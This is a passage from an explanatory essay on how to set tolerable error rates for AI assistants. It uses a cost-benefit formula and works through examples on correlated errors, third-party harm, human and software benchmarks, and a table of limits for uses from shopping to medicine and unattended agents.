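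An average is also of little use to someone who cannot survive the loss. An unusual €1 million claim that a large hospital group can treat as a cost of business might force a small practice to close. Where errors can kill or bankrupt someone, it makes more sense to set a separate, much stricter limit for the worst outcomes, as the FAA does, than to count on ordinary successes to offset them.

Errors that many users share raise a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use assistants, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of giving a patient a dangerously wrong dose. If the errors are independent, about one pharmacy a year makes the mistake, and the local hospital can treat the patient. If the pharmacies all use the same assistant, and its errors always affect all of them at once, most years pass without an error, but in about one year in 1,000, 1,000 patients need treatment together.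 The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the second could do far more harm.

A second assistant that tends to fail on the same questions as the first is also a weak check, so a company should measure d on real errors rather than infer it from the second assistant's overall accuracy.

Finally, the person who decides whether to use an assistant may not be the one its errors harm, as the Munich publishers found. If an error does harm H to other people, the limit that takes everyone into account is

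e < b / (b + L + H)

A shopper who asks whether a seller is honest might have b = 1 and L = 5, like the tourist. If a false accusation does the seller 100 units of harm, counting that harm lowers the limit from 17% to just under 1%, but the shopper has no selfish reason to keep to the lower limit.

### Matching a person or matching software

Those who think an assistant only needs to match the alternative are often comparing it with a person. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. If so, requiring no more than one error in 10,000 would rule out an assistant that made a tenth as many mistakes as the person it replaced.

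An assistant should be held to a person's error rate only if the two cost the same and their errors do the same harm. Suppose a company's support staff answer 1% of questions wrongly, a wrong answer costs €100 whether it comes from staff or an assistant, and the assistant costs €4 less per question to run. Staff errors cost an average of €1 per question, so the assistant is cheaper overall if its errors cost less than €5 per question, which means an error rate below 5%.

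Customers might see it differently. If they bear the €100 and the company keeps the €4, they are worse off as soon as the assistant makes more mistakes than the staff did. They might accept more errors in return for lower prices or an answer at midnight, when no staff are available.

Some also argue that a machine must do far better than a person, perhaps a hundred times better, before people will accept it. People forgive human mistakes more readily, and a company whose machine replaces thousands of people becomes responsible for all the remaining errors. Suppose human drivers in a country cause 1,000 deaths a year, and one company's self-driving cars could replace them all and cause 200. The country would save 800 lives a year, but the company would face 200 grieving families, and perhaps 200 lawsuits, that it could avoid by staying out of the market.

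In the formula, this is a claim that L is much larger for a machine's errors. In the customer-service example, if the assistant saved nothing, its errors would have to cost €10,000 each instead of €100 to justify a standard 100 times stricter. That cost is plausible for an error that ends up in the news, but not for a typical wrong answer about a delivery date.

The surveys only partly support the argument. Respondents in Sweden and Copenhagen wanted AI to make fewer mistakes than people, but German respondents set similar error limits for algorithms and experts.

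The stricter standard is not necessarily better for everyone, even where the argument correctly predicts what companies will do. If the country kept the cars off its roads until they caused only 10 deaths a year, it would lose 800 lives for every year it waited. It could instead change who pays, for example by requiring insurance that compensates families without a lawsuit, so that a company that reduces deaths does not go bankrupt.

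Still, it is often reasonable to expect an assistant to be as reliable as conventional software, because software is often the best alternative. Someone who wants to add up a column of figures can use a spreadsheet, which almost never gets the sum wrong. An assistant that is right 99% of the time offers little or no gain over the spreadsheet, so b and the tolerable error rate are both close to zero. The same person might accept many more errors from an assistant that explains a letter from the tax office, if the alternative is to guess what it means.

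A comparison with people also has to use the person the user would otherwise consult. A general practitioner is a fair benchmark for someone who can get an appointment tomorrow, but not for someone who lives hours from a clinic or for a specialist who wants a second opinion on a difficult scan. A person may also have advantages that an error rate doesn't measure, such as noticing that the patient has asked the wrong question.

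### Limits for different uses

The table gives the main factor that determines the limit for each use. Most of its numbers depend on the stated assumptions and would change with different costs.

| Use | What mostly decides the limit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Casual questions | How little a wrong answer costs | 17% if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good |
| Shopping | Whether the buyer can return a wrong purchase | 9% if a good choice saves €2 and a return costs €20 |
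| Navigation | Whether the error means a late arrival or a dangerous road | No supported limit. Google's figure of about 3% inaccurate arrival times does not cover dangerous roads |
| Coding | Whether tests catch errors before anyone relies on the code | 9% untested or 33% tested, if a right change saves 30 minutes, a missed error costs 300, and a 10-minute test catches 90% of errors |
| Law | Whether someone reads the cited sources | 0.5% unchecked or 8% checked, with the costs in the lawyer's example |
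| Medicine | Which errors are dangerous, and what care the patient could get otherwise | 5% of chest-pain emergencies missed, the most that Swedish physicians would accept from an AI, compared with 16% for a nurse |
| Unattended agents | How many actions nobody can undo | 0.02% per step for 99% success over 50 independent steps, if any error spoils the task |
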